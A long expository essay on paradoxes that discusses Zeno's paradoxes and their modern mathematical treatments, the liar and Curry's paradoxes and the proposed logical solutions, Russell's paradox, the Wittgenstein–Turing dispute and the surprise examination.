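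Common sense is a poor guide to infinite sums, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. If you group the terms of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … in pairs, you get (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, which seems to be 0. But you can also write the series as 1 − (1 − 1 + 1 − …). The bracket contains the original series, which seemed to be 0, so the sum now seems to be 1. By Cauchy's definition the series has no sum, because its running totals alternate between 1 and 0. Before Cauchy, someone who told Zeno that the stages obviously add up to a finite time was relying on the same kind of intuition that gives this series two different sums.

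A consistent definition may still be the wrong one for distances and times. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, pointed out that even ordinary addition doesn't work for everything. If you mix a litre of alcohol with a litre of water, you get less than two litres. But there is good evidence that Cauchy's definition is the right one for runners. It gives the same time as comparing the runners' positions without using an infinite series, and real runners overtake each other at the times these calculations predict.

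The Achilles goes wrong in concluding that Achilles "never" overtakes the tortoise. Whenever he reaches a point that the tortoise has left, the tortoise is still ahead. But all these arrivals happen before 11 1/9 seconds, so they leave open what happens at that moment. The argument shows only that he doesn't overtake during the stages, while "never" means at no time at all. Thomson credits Whitehead with pointing out a play on the word "never" here. The mistake is easy to make, because someone who imagines the stages one by one never gets to the end of them, and may suppose that Achilles doesn't either.

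This diagnosis assumes there is a point for Achilles to arrive at. The distances 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approach √2, which is not a fraction. If a track had points only at fractional distances, a runner could pass all of these, but there would be no point at √2 to arrive at. In 1872 Richard Dedekind filled such gaps by defining each real number as a way of dividing all the fractions into a lower group and an upper group. For √2, the lower group contains the negative fractions and those whose squares are less than 2.

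Georg Cantor developed a theory of infinite orderings, which showed that it makes mathematical sense for an item to come after infinitely many others with none immediately before it. The number 1 has this position if you write the positive whole numbers as 2, 3, 4, …, 1. The points on Achilles' run have the same kind of order. He passes those at 100, 110, 111 and 111.1 metres and so on, and then reaches 111 1/9 metres, so his run can have an end without having a last stage.

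### Russell on the Arrow

The Arrow needs a different answer because it does not depend on adding anything up. Bertrand Russell gave one in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903). He denied that there is a state of motion and wrote that "Motion consists merely in the occupation of different places at different times" (quoted in *Motion and Change of Place*). He added that the places must form a continuous path. Philosophers call this the "at-at" theory, because to move is to be at one place at one time and at another place at another time.

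Suppose an arrow flies at 50 metres per second. At any given instant it occupies a space exactly equal to itself, as Zeno assumed, and travels no distance. It does not follow that the arrow is at rest, because whether it is moving depends on where it is shortly before and afterwards. The flying arrow and one hanging motionless in the same place would look the same in an instantaneous photograph, but a tenth of a second later the flying arrow would be 5 metres ahead.

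The calculus also gives the arrow a speed at an instant, which is the limit of its average speeds over shorter and shorter periods around that instant. The arrow covers 5 metres in a tenth of a second and half a metre in a hundredth, so its average speed is always 50 metres per second, and so is the limit. Zeno could not conclude that the speed is 0 because the arrow travels no distance during the instant, since dividing that distance by the instant's duration would give 0/0, which is not a number.

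Russell and Aristotle gave different diagnoses. Aristotle's main objection was that time does not consist of instants. Russell accepted that time consists of instants and rejected Zeno's claim that whatever occupies a space equal to itself is at rest. Aristotle also had a reason to reject that claim. But he thought that nothing can move at an instant, whereas users of the calculus hold that an arrow can.

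Some philosophers have found Russell's account hard to believe. The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought it absurd that "movement is composed of immobilities". Others prefer to say that at each instant a flying arrow has some tendency to be elsewhere that a resting arrow lacks. They disagree about what motion is, but all of them can believe that arrows fly.

### Grünbaum on points without size

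Russell's account treats a path as a collection of points, which brings back Bayle's objection that points without size cannot add up to anything with size. Aristotle had discussed a similar argument, and Simplicius thought that it came from Zeno. Applied to a metre-long rod, it runs as follows:

1. If the rod is divisible everywhere, imagine that someone has divided it everywhere.
2. The remaining parts have no length, since anything with length is still divisible.
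3. Parts without length have a total length of zero, however many there are.
4. Therefore, the rod has no length.

In *A Consistent Conception of The Extended Linear Continuum*, Grünbaum (1952) observed that physicists routinely treat a line as made up of points of zero length, and a period of time as made up of instants of zero duration. He defended this practice with measure theory, a general theory of length, area and volume that Henri Lebesgue and others developed in the twentieth century. In this theory, a segment from a to b has length b − a, and a single point has length 0. If one can number the separate parts of something 1, 2, 3 and so on, its length is the sum of their lengths. Any collection of points that one can number this way therefore has length 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0.

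Cantor had proved that nobody can number all the points in a segment. Any numbered list of the numbers between 0 and 1, written as decimals, leaves out at least one. We can construct a missing number one digit at a time. Its first digit is 4 if the first number on the list has 5 as its first digit, and 5 otherwise. Its second digit depends in the same way on the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new number differs from each number on the list in at least one digit, so it is not on the list.

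So the rule for adding lengths does not cover all the points of the rod at once, and line 3 is unjustified. Even a more powerful rule could not give the rod's length from the number of its points, because a one-metre rod and a two-metre rod have equally many points, all of length zero. Doubling each point's distance from the left end pairs the points of the one-metre rod one-to-one with those of the two-metre rod. A rod's length depends on how far apart its end points are.

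Philosophers still argue about whether this is the best reply, though nobody in the debate thinks that rods have no length. Ehrlich (2014), in *An Essay in Honor of Adolf Grünbaum’s Ninetieth Birthday*, called Grünbaum's answer "now standard" and offered one that he thought superior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ehrlich thinks one could even stipulate that the zeros add up to zero, because the length of a line is not the sum of the lengths of its points. The encyclopedia also describes work from 2022 by Reese and colleagues, who think that Aristotle's argument assumes only that a point can be no bigger than any line that contains it, and does not depend on adding zeros. They argue that the argument in this form still troubled mathematicians in the 1880s, until Émile Borel resolved it.

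### Thomson's lamp

Adding up the times for the stages of a run shows how long they take, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can perform infinitely many acts. Thomson began with an argument much like the Dichotomy: to complete a journey you must complete infinitely many journeys, and nobody can do that, so nobody completes a journey. Some of his contemporaries rejected the first premise. Their position, in Thomson's words, was "You couldn't, but you don't need to". Others rejected the second premise and held that "You must, but you can". Each group accepted one premise, took the conclusion to be false, and inferred that the other premise was false.

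Russell had argued that someone could complete an infinite series of tasks by doing each in half the time of the one before. He called this only "medically" impossible. Thomson named such a feat a "super-task" and tried to show that it leads to a contradiction. Suppose a lamp is off, and pressing its button switches it between on and off. Someone presses the button once in the first minute, again in the next half-minute, again in the next quarter-minute, and so on. After two minutes, the lamp must be either on or off. But it cannot be on, because he never turned it on without turning it off again, and it cannot be off, because after first turning it on he never turned it off without turning it on again.

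Benacerraf (1962) replied in *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics* that the argument is invalid. The instructions determine the lamp's state at every moment before two minutes, but not at two minutes. Suppose Aladdin and Bernard both follow them, and at two minutes Aladdin's lamp is on and Bernard's is off. Neither outcome contradicts the instructions. Thomson's reasons for saying the lamp cannot be on apply only to earlier moments, when someone was about to press the button again. To get a contradiction, he would need the further premise that the lamp's earlier states logically determine its final state.

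Thomson had also represented switching the lamp on as adding 1 and switching it off as subtracting 1, so that its final state corresponds to the sum of 1 − 1 + 1 − …. Mathematicians give this series the sum 1/2 under a definition of "sum" different from Cauchy's, but a lamp must be either on or off. Benacerraf answered that the running totals represent the lamp's state after each finite number of presses, but that this gives no reason to expect the sum to represent its state after all of them.

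Further details sometimes settle the final state. Imagine an ideal ball that bounces infinitely many times on a metal plate, each bounce taking half as long as the last, and then lies still on the plate. If the ball completes a circuit whenever it touches the plate, a lamp in that circuit flashes infinitely often and ends up on. If contact breaks the circuit instead, the lamp ends up off.

Benacerraf thought that nobody had proved super-tasks either possible or impossible. In the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox*, John Norton likewise doubts that any argument about the final state shows that completing infinitely many actions is inherently impossible.

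Thomson did not think his lamp argument ruled out ordinary running. A runner who crosses a stadium covers infinitely many distances, but this is just another description of her one run. This is close to Aristotle's view that an unbroken run has infinitely many parts only potentially. Aristotle also held that she could not actually stop at every halfway point, but modern mathematics gives less support to this claim. Suppose she runs the first 100 metres in 10 seconds and rests for 10, runs the next 50 metres in 5 seconds and rests for 5, and so on. Her runs and her rests each total 20 seconds, so a continuous path brings her to the 200-metre line after 40 seconds. No human body could start and stop so quickly, but the description contains no contradiction.

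Benacerraf also noticed that passing every point before the finish does not logically guarantee arriving. He imagined a genie who shrinks in proportion to the distance left, so that he is an eighth of his original height when an eighth of the course remains. Nothing is left of him at the finish, so he occupies every earlier point but never the last one. Likewise, the sum of the series does not prove that Achilles is still there at 11 1/9 seconds. We believe that he is because we know from experience that runners do not shrink to nothing.

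### What is still in dispute

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the modern treatment the Standard Solution and reports that experts widely agree it resolves the paradoxes acceptably. Accepting it means giving up some natural beliefs, such as that every instant has a next instant and that a longer line must have more points. A minority of philosophers object to giving up these beliefs, or think that mathematicians have mistaken their description of motion for motion itself.

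There are several other mathematical treatments. *The Aristotelian Continuum. A Formal Characterization* (Roeper 2006) formalizes Aristotle's view that a line can be divided without end but has no ultimate parts. Constructivists, who accept only mathematical objects that someone could in principle construct, reject the completed infinities in the Standard Solution. In the twentieth century, Abraham Robinson revived infinitesimals with consistent rules, and one can resolve Zeno's paradoxes with them too. Space either has infinitesimal parts or does not, but mathematics with infinitesimals and mathematics without them both seem to fit everything physicists have observed.

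Physics may still change the diagnosis. Nearly all physical theories treat space and time as continuous, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quantum theories of gravity probably imply that they are not. If there is a smallest distance, the second line of the Dichotomy is false, because a runner does not have to reach a halfway point before every point. If space is continuous, the false line is the fourth, which claims that nobody can reach an unlimited number of points in a limited time. Someone who thinks these possibilities equally likely has a doubt of 0.5 about each line. Her doubts add up to 1, so she can be certain that the runner crosses the stadium even though she has no idea which of the two lines is false.

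### Whether the diagnosis vindicated the early critics

Diogenes' onlookers could see him walking, so they rejected the claim that nothing moves. If Zeno had shown that continuous motion involves a contradiction, they would have had to reinterpret what they saw, perhaps by supposing that space is not continuous. Cauchy and his successors later gave a consistent description of continuous motion, so Zeno's arguments do not force anyone to do this.

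Theorems about limits did not provide independent evidence that anything moves. A follower of Parmenides could accept all of them and still hold that all motion is an illusion. The main argument for applying them to real runners is that they belong to successful physical theories, which physicists test by observing things that move. The diagnosis therefore agrees with the early rejection of Zeno's conclusion but cannot replace the observations behind that rejection, because anyone who applies the diagnosis to the world already relies on observations of the same kind.

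Belief in motion did not depend on this diagnosis succeeding, either. In the early twentieth century, Bergson, William James and Whitehead argued that Zeno's paradoxes show that time does not consist of instants. They thought his reasoning was a serious objection to the mathematical account of time, and they rejected that account rather than the reality of motion.

The early critics were much less successful at identifying where Zeno had gone wrong. According to the Standard Solution, Aristotle was right that the runner has enough time, but wrong to deny that a line can consist of points and that completed infinities exist. Most scholars agreed with him about infinity for many centuries.

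Aristotle still had some answer to Zeno. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some ancient replies arguably should have satisfied Zeno, and cites Sattler's view that matching distances with times, as Aristotle did in his first answer, was a crucial advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Aristotle had no theory for calculating the finite time. But nobody then could add up infinitely many terms, so Zeno could not have shown that the total was infinite either.

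By the standards of the time, Aristotle's first answer defeated the argument that the runner runs out of time, though Aristotle himself saw that it was not a complete diagnosis. Zeno is therefore a less extreme case than the dates suggest. For most of the two thousand years before Cauchy, people who rejected Zeno's conclusion had an answer that most scholars accepted. They lacked a rigorous theory of infinite sums, but they did not need one to know that a runner can cross a stadium.

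## The liar paradox, Curry's paradox and the failure of proposed solutions (1901 to 2026)

Aristotle's answer to Zeno satisfied most scholars for centuries. No answer to the liar paradox has been as widely accepted, although logicians have worked out many in full mathematical detail since the 1930s.

### Deriving the contradiction

The ancient liar says that he is speaking falsely, and one can reply that his sentence is neither true nor false. Modern logicians usually use the sentence L, "L is not true", instead. The same reply doesn't help with L, because if L is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it states.

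The argument relies on the rule that a sentence is true exactly when what it says is so. This truth rule lets us infer from any sentence that it is true, and infer the sentence itself from the claim that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* sets out the derivation in symbols. In words, it runs as follows:

1. Either L is true or L is not true.
2. Suppose that L is true. Then what it says is so, and it says that L is not true. So L is both true and not true.
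3. Suppose instead that L is not true. That is what L says, so L is true. So L is again both true and not true.
4. Therefore, L is both true and not true.
5. Therefore, every number is even.

Line 1 is an instance of the law of excluded middle, which states that for any sentence A, either A or not A. Line 5 depends on explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies everything. By line 4, L is true, so either L is true or every number is even. But line 4 also says that L is not true, so every number is even. The same argument would work with any other sentence in place of "every number is even".

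Banning sentences that refer to themselves would not help much. In an example from the philosopher Charles Parsons, somebody writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that he is in room 101. The same words would have been harmless if he had written them next door. Stephen Yablo devised a version in which, he argued, no sentence refers to itself even indirectly. Suppose each person in an endless queue says that nobody further back is speaking truly. If somebody is speaking truly, the person behind her is not, so someone further back is, which contradicts what she said. So nobody in the queue is speaking truly. But then what each person said about the people behind is true, which is also a contradiction.

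### Curry's paradox

In 1942 the American logician Haskell Curry published a paradox about properties that does not need the word "not". Peter Geach and Martin Löb published versions about truth in 1955, and Löb credited his to an anonymous referee, whom historians have since identified as Leon Henkin. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then every number is even".

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then what C says is so: if C is true, then every number is even.
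3. From lines 1 and 2, every number is even. *(This uses the supposition twice.)*
4. Line 3 followed from supposing that C is true. So, without supposing anything, if C is true, then every number is even. *(This counts the two uses as one.)*
5. That is what C says, so C is true.
6. From lines 4 and 5, every number is even.

Contraction is the principle that whatever follows from an assumption used twice also follows from the same assumption used once. Line 3 uses the supposition directly and again through line 2. If each use needed its own "if", line 4 would be only "If C is true, then if C is true, every number is even". Contraction lets us shorten this to the line we need, "If C is true, every number is even".

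Curry's argument is easy to parody. If we replace "every number is even" with either "God exists" or "God does not exist", the argument proves that instead. Gaunilo had to think of an island to show that Anselm's reasoning proved too much. With Curry's argument we only have to change the last few words, so we can tell that it is worthless even when we don't know whether its conclusion is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) explains why the missing "not" matters. Some logicians had hoped to deal with the liar with an unusual theory of negation, but Geach objected that no such theory could deal with Curry's paradox. Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, for example, gives every sentence the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½. "Not A" has the value 1 minus the value of A, so L is harmless if its value is ½. "If A, then B" has the value 1 if A's value is no greater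 than B's, and otherwise 1 minus A's value, plus B's value. C can also have the value ½, because 1 − ½ + 0 = ½.

Let D be the sentence "If D is true, then if D is true, every number is even", and suppose that "D is true" always has the same truth value as D.

- If D has the value 1, the inner conditional has the value 0, so the whole sentence has the value 0.
- If D has the value 0, the whole sentence has the value 1.
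- If D has the value ½, the inner conditional has the value ½, so the whole sentence has the value 1.

So D cannot have any of the three values. Moh Shaw-Kwei pointed out in 1954 that this logic fails for such sentences.

### Tarski's levels

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski concluded in the 1930s that a language that obeys ordinary logic and can describe its own grammar cannot define truth for all its own sentences. He therefore defined truth for one language, the object language, in a richer one, the metalanguage. The object language has no word for its own truth, so nobody can form L in it. Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a third language, and so on. Quine's numbered truth words, which block Grelling's antinomy, follow this plan.

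In Tarski's hierarchy of languages, "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" uses two different words for "true". Saul Kripke pointed out in 1975 that some ordinary claims don't fit the levels at all. Suppose Ann testifies that everything Bob says is true, and Bob testifies that everything Ann says is true. Each claim would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Yet both claims are plainly false if each witness also lied about the weather.

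A revenge paradox is a new paradox built from the notions in a proposed solution to an earlier one. The revenge paradox for Tarski's solution uses the sentence "This sentence is not true at any level". If it is true at some level, it is not true at any. So it is not true at any level, which is what it says. A follower of Tarski has to deny that anyone can speak of all the levels at once, but stating that denial seems to require speaking of all of them.

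Her best reply may be to follow Tyler Burge, who in 1979 suggested that context fixes the level of "true", much as it fixes what "here" refers to. We use "true" at one level when we work out that L is defective, and at a higher level when we conclude that L is therefore true, so we don't contradict ourselves. Burge's approach has the advantage of treating revenge as the thing to be explained. But its defenders must still restrict talk of "all contexts", and some accept that nobody can talk about absolutely everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lorenzo Rossi argued in 2023 that they need not accept this.

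### Kripke's stages

Kripke wanted a single word "true" that can apply to sentences containing that word. He started with a language in which it is not yet settled whether "true" applies to any given sentence, and filled in the word's meaning in stages. At each stage, we work out which sentences are true or false given what the previous stage settled. Dashes in this small example mark sentences not yet settled.

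| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Snow is white. | true | true | true | true |
| B: A is true. | – | true | true | true |
| E: B is not true. | – | – | false | false |
| F: Either A is true or L is true. | – | true | true | true |
| T: T is true. | – | – | – | – |
| L: L is not true. | – | – | – | – |

A does not contain the word "true", so we can settle it at once. That settles B at stage 1, which settles E at stage 2. F is true as soon as one of its halves is, so it doesn't matter that the other half concerns L. Neither stage 3 nor any later stage settles anything new. Kripke called this a fixed point. Richer languages need infinitely many stages to reach one. At a fixed point, any sentence and the claim that it is true are both true, both false or both unsettled.

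T and L never get a value, but for different reasons. L cannot consistently be either true or false. T could consistently be either, but nothing determines which. Eldridge-Smith, in *Defusing a Paradox to a Hypodox*, calls a sentence like T a hypodox.

Line 1 of the liar derivation also has no truth value, so Kripke's approach blocks the argument at the start. But the resulting logic is very weak. When "If A, then B" means "Either not A, or B", even "If L is true, then L is true" has no truth value. Nobody using this language can state the truth rule for every sentence, although the language was designed to satisfy it.

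Critics' main objection is that Kripke's followers cannot state their own solution in the language they propose. L does not become true at any stage. But if we say in Kripke's language that L is not true, we have asserted L, and we are back at line 3.

One reply is to finish the construction with an extra step and count every unsettled sentence as not true. Čulina, in *How to Conquer the Liar*, defends this step as a shift to a new way of evaluating sentences, which lets us say that the old one failed. Ordinary logic then applies again, and we can say that L is not true. But the truth rule now holds only for sentences settled before the extra step. L is an exception, since we can assert L but must deny that it is true.

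### Priest and true contradictions

Graham Priest accepts the derivation as far as line 4. He has argued that truth is the aim of assertion, that this supports both the truth rule and excluded middle, and that L is therefore both true and not true. He rejects only explosion. In his Logic of Paradox, some sentences are both true and false, and the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", which led to line 5, can fail. If A is both true and false and B is only false, then "A or B" and "not A" are both true, but B is not.

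Giving up disjunctive syllogism is a serious loss. If your keys are in the car or in the house, and they are not in the car, you use this rule to conclude that they are in the house. Priest can still reason this way where he has no reason to expect contradictions, but he can't treat the rule as a law of logic.

Critics object that Priest has no way to say that a sentence is true and not also false. Suppose he introduces the words "just true" for this purpose. The sentence "This sentence is not just true" then creates a new contradiction. Priest can accept this one as well, but his critics reply that if "just true" can both apply and fail to apply to a sentence, we rule nothing out by using it. His best answer is that we rule something out by refusing to believe it, and need no special word to do so.

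Curry's paradox is harder for Priest than the liar, because it ends in a claim he rejects, such as "Every number is even", rather than a contradiction he might accept. To block the argument, he gives up contraction for his conditional but keeps the rule that takes us from "If A, then B" and "A" to "B". This means he treats Curry's sentence differently from the liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this is a fault, since two arguments of the same general form may still go wrong in different places.

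### Field's conditional and logics without contraction

In 2008, the American philosopher Hartry Field tried to repair Kripke's approach. He also gives up excluded middle for sentences like L, though not for ordinary mathematics or physics. He adds a new "if … then" for which "If A, then A" always holds, so he can state the truth rule for every sentence. To avoid Curry's paradox, he has to give up the principle used in line 4, that if B follows from A, then "If A, then B" is true.

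Field also adds the word "determinately", so he can say that L is not determinately true. The revenge sentence is "This sentence is not determinately true". Field answers that this sentence is not determinately determinately true, and he has infinitely many increasingly strong versions of "determinately" for further sentences of this kind. If a critic tries "This sentence is not determinately true in any of these senses", Field has to say that no single notion covers all the senses. This looks similar to what Tarski's followers say about levels, though Field needs only one word for "true".

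A more recent paradox creates a problem for his treatment of line 4. Let V be the sentence "The argument from V to 'every number is even' is valid". Suppose V is true. Then the argument is valid and its premise is true, so every number is even. We have just derived "every number is even" from V, so the argument from V to that conclusion seems to be valid, which makes V true. Therefore every number is even. Beall and Murzi stress in *Two Flavors of Curry's Paradox* (2013) that a solution to the usual version does not automatically solve this one. It is much odder to say that B follows from A but the argument from A to B is not valid than to say that a conditional can fail when its second part follows from its first.

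Logicians who give up contraction altogether can also answer the paradox about V, because its derivation uses the supposition twice. The liar derivation does too. In line 2, we use "L is true" once to infer that L is not true, and again as half of the contradiction. Without contraction, we must count each use, and "and" has two meanings. One kind of "A and B" lets us use either part but not both, as a pound coin may buy a tea or a coffee but not both. The other kind lets us use both parts.

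It is much harder to see why a supposition should be gone once it is used than why a coin is gone once it is spent. In 2023, Brian Porter constructed a revenge paradox like V at the level of which inferences follow from other inferences. None of the earlier logical responses resolves it, including those that reject contraction, and he constructed similar paradoxes at every higher level. Defenders can try to apply one remedy at all the levels, but logicians were still arguing in 2025 about which solutions do this uniformly.

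### Why revenge keeps coming back

The five responses stop the two derivations at different places.

| Response | Where the liar derivation stops | Where Curry's derivation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tarski's levels | Lines 2 and 3, which use the truth rule | Lines 2 and 5, which use the truth rule |
| Kripke's fixed points | Line 1 | Line 4 |
| Priest's true contradictions | Line 5 | Line 4 |
| Field's conditional | Line 1 | Line 4 |
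| Logics without contraction | Lines 2 and 3, which use a supposition twice | Line 3 |

Some revenge paradoxes follow a recipe that William Reinhardt described in 1986 and Andrew Bacon developed in 2015. Suppose someone keeps ordinary logic and says that the truth rule holds only for "well-behaved" sentences, whatever she means by that. Let W be the sentence "Either W is not well-behaved or W is not true".

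1. Suppose that W is well-behaved. Then the truth rule applies to it.
2. If W is true, then one of its halves holds. But W is well-behaved and true, so neither half holds.
3. If W is not true, then its second half holds, so by the truth rule W is true.
4. Both cases are contradictory, so W is not well-behaved.
5. But then the first half of W holds. So W.

She has now proved both W and that W is one of the badly behaved sentences. She therefore has to assert a sentence that her own theory classes as defective, which is awkward but not a contradiction. Some philosophers think this refutes her theory, and others think it accurately describes sentences like the liar.

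Recent systems have similar drawbacks. *Visibility Theory* (2026) presents a formal system that avoids the contradiction and deals with a revenge sentence made from its own vocabulary. But both the liar sentence and the statement that it is not true can be proved in this system, as in Kripke's construction with the extra step. *From Liar Paradox to Incongruent Sets* (2026) represents the liar as two claims, "L is true" and "L is not true", and adds only the rule that each excludes the other. This is consistent because both claims may fail. But line 1 of the derivation requires one of them to hold, so the proposal leaves out part of what makes the liar hard.

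*Development Processes* (2025) examines a theory that Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard introduced in 1987. In their theory, one can infer that a sentence is true only after proving the sentence. This rules out line 3, where the inference starts from a supposition. *Development Processes* credits the theory with a deep explanation of the liar. The main drawback it reports is that, for a certain property, one can prove of each number separately that it has the property, and also prove that not all numbers have it.

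According to Eldridge-Smith, a correct solution must justify the principle it restricts as well as restrict it. By that standard, most of these proposals still only prevent the paradoxes. Charles Chihara, who distinguished prevention from diagnosis, suggested as his own diagnosis that speakers accept the truth rule by convention and that the convention is inconsistent. Matti Eklund later developed a similar idea. An inconsistent convention would explain why every step of the argument looks right to anyone who knows the language. But it doesn't determine which uses of the rule to keep, so the preventative problem would remain even if Chihara is right.

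As of its July 2026 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article still presented all these families of solutions as viable. Their defenders disagree about nearly every line of the two derivations, but they all deny that every number is even.

### Mathematics after Russell's paradox

Russell's paradox raised the question of whether an unresolved contradiction does any harm. Gottlob Frege, a German logician, had tried to derive arithmetic from logic, and he assumed that every condition determines a class. His system therefore contained Russell's class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which leads to a contradiction. By explosion, the system proves every statement, including 3 × 4 = 13. Changing the logic of "not" would not have saved it, because Curry's paradox, which does not use "not", also has a version for classes. Akama and Miyamoto (2008) derive an arbitrary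 sentence A from the class of all x such that, if x is a member of x, then A.

Russell wrote to Frege about the contradiction in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* was already at the printer. Frege added an appendix with a repair, but logicians later found that the repair also led to contradictions.

Other mathematicians carried on with their work. In the same year, Henri Lebesgue published the theory of measure, which deals with classes of points throughout and which Grünbaum later used against Zeno. Lebesgue did not need to know which classes exist in general, because the classes he used were collections of points on a line. Nobody began to doubt that 3 × 4 = 12 either, because nobody's belief in it had depended on Frege's proof. Russell argued in 1907 that we believe the basic principles of mathematics largely because they lead to results that are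 obviously true. On this view, a contradiction in the foundations is evidence against the foundations rather than against arithmetic.

Zermelo's 1908 repair lets a mathematician form a set by picking out members of a set she already has, but not from a condition alone. Given a set S, she can form the set of all members of S that are not members of themselves. If this set belonged to S, Russell's contradiction would follow, so it doesn't belong to S. The argument now proves only that no set contains everything, much as the barber paradox proves only that there is no such barber. Mathematicians have found no contradiction in Zermelo's system since. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so their confidence in it still rests partly on the fact that no one has found a contradiction.

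Curry's own first system of logic was also inconsistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haskell Brooks Curry (1900-1982)*, the system's consistent core later became a kind of prototype for functional programming languages, in which programs can operate on other programs.

### Wittgenstein, Turing and the bridge

In 1939 Ludwig Wittgenstein lectured at Cambridge on the foundations of mathematics, and Alan Turing attended. The University of Bergen's *Wittgenstein vs. Turing on consistency and contradictions in mathematics* summarises their dispute. Wittgenstein mocked mathematicians' fear of contradictions as "superstitious". He thought the liar paradox was a useless game with words, and asked what harm it could do. Turing answered that the harm would come in applications, where a hidden contradiction in a system might cause a bridge to fall down.

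Wittgenstein asked how Turing could know that a bridge would fall, since that is a question for physics. Turing replied that someone who learned to multiply in Frege's system could use Russell's paradox to get a wrong answer. Wittgenstein said that we would not call this multiplying.

*Contradictions and falling bridges* (2020) interprets Wittgenstein as holding that if a bridge falls, either somebody miscalculated or the mathematics did not fit the bridge. On this reading, a contradiction need not force anyone to revise a practice that works. *Not a difference of opinion* (2024) argues that Wittgenstein was trying to find out what Turing meant, in particular whether he was making an empirical prediction, and was not denying that disasters would happen.

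Wittgenstein had a point that engineers don't calculate the load on a beam by first proving a contradiction about classes. An engineer who proved that 3 × 4 = 13 would reject the proof, because she can check the answer by counting. Mathematicians in 1902 treated Frege's system in much the same way.

His reply is much weaker when nobody can check the answer. Suppose the engineer uses a new theory to calculate something she cannot measure or work out in any other way, and her long derivation passes through the contradiction without her noticing. If the result looks reasonable, she has no absurd conclusion to reject, so she builds the bridge. Aristotle had a similar reason for wanting to know where a bad argument goes wrong.

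### Whether rejecting the liar needs observation

People can reject line 4 of the liar paradox without observing anything, whereas Diogenes' onlookers had to see him walk. Line 4 is a contradiction, and most people think logic alone rules out contradictions.

The ban on contradictions is less independent of the liar argument than eyesight was of Zeno's, though it may seem a better ground for rejection. Zeno's premises included no claim about whether the onlookers could trust their eyes. The liar derivation uses very basic principles of logic and truth, and shows that they cannot all be right. Anyone prepared to give up excluded middle or contraction needs a reason for treating the ban on contradictions as safer than those principles. Most philosophers do find it safer and would be hard to persuade otherwise. Priest does not, so pointing out that line 4 is a contradiction will not persuade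 him to reject it.

Priest even agrees that line 4 is false, but he thinks it is also true. So he believes the conclusion is false, which is usually all that rejecting it involves, but he also accepts it.

In standard probability theory every contradiction has probability 0, so for anyone who accepts the theory, the probabilities that each of the principles behind line 4 is false must add up to at least 1. Priest would not accept that every contradiction has probability 0, and other critics of ordinary logic may also want to change the theory.

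Line 5 is different, because everyone in the debate rejects it and we can choose its wording. If we replace "every number is even" with "nobody has ever crossed a room", Diogenes can refute it by walking across one, and Priest will agree that he has done so. The walk shows that there is a mistake somewhere between line 1 and line 5, but not whether it comes before line 4, as most logicians think, or after it, as Priest does.

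## The surprise examination (1943 to 2026)

In the surprise examination, an event publicly refutes the conclusion of an argument, as Diogenes's walk across the room did. The puzzle probably began in Sweden in 1943 or 1944, when Lennart Ekbom noticed something odd about an announcement of a surprise drill. Chow (1998) remarked in *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* that most people who hear the puzzle think they see the mistake at once. Yet nearly a hundred papers on it had appeared by then, and there was still no consensus.

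### The exam on Wednesday

A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week, on one day from Monday to Friday, and that it will be a surprise, meaning that the students will not know the evening before that it is coming. The students reason as follows.

1. Suppose the exam is on Friday. By Thursday evening there will have been no exam, so the students will know that it must be on Friday. It will not be a surprise, so it cannot be on Friday.
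2. Suppose the exam is on Thursday. On Wednesday evening only Thursday and Friday will be left, and line 1 has ruled out Friday. The students will know that the exam must be on Thursday, so it cannot be on Thursday either.
3. The same reasoning rules out Wednesday, then Tuesday, then Monday.
4. Therefore, the teacher cannot give a surprise exam next week.

She gives the exam on Wednesday, and it surprises them. So line 4 is false, and there is a mistake somewhere in the first three lines.

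The students could have rejected line 4 without waiting for Wednesday. Anyone who believes it expects no exam at all, so an exam on any day would surprise them. Chow also reports an unpublished calculation by Karl Narveson, in which the teacher gives an exam every week and picks the day at random. The exams are most surprising on average if the probability is about 16% for Monday, 17% each for Tuesday and Wednesday, 18% for Thursday and 32% for Friday. If there has been no exam by Tuesday evening, even students who know these figures will be only about 25% confident that it is the next day. This teacher can't promise a surprise every week, because when the exam falls on Friday, the students will be certain of it by Thursday evening.

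### Whether the students know what the teacher told them

In his 1948 reply, D. J. O'Connor accepted the students' reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared the announcement to "I am not speaking now", which is consistent but cannot be true when somebody says it. On this view, a teacher who wants to surprise her class should not announce the examination. In Quine's terms, O'Connor took the paradox to be veridical.

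Michael Scriven pointed out in 1951 that the announcement can come true, since the teacher can give the exam and surprise everyone. O'Connor's comparison fails because the announcement tells the students only that there will be an exam, not when.

In 1952 Paul Weiss suggested that the students cannot know that the announcement is true because statements about what people will freely choose to do are not yet true or false. Quine agreed in 1953 that the students do not know it, but he kept the principle that every statement is true or false. He thought the absurd result of their reasoning showed only that they were wrong to assume they knew the announcement to be true. Without that knowledge, they cannot be sure on Thursday evening that there will be an exam on Friday, so line 1 fails.

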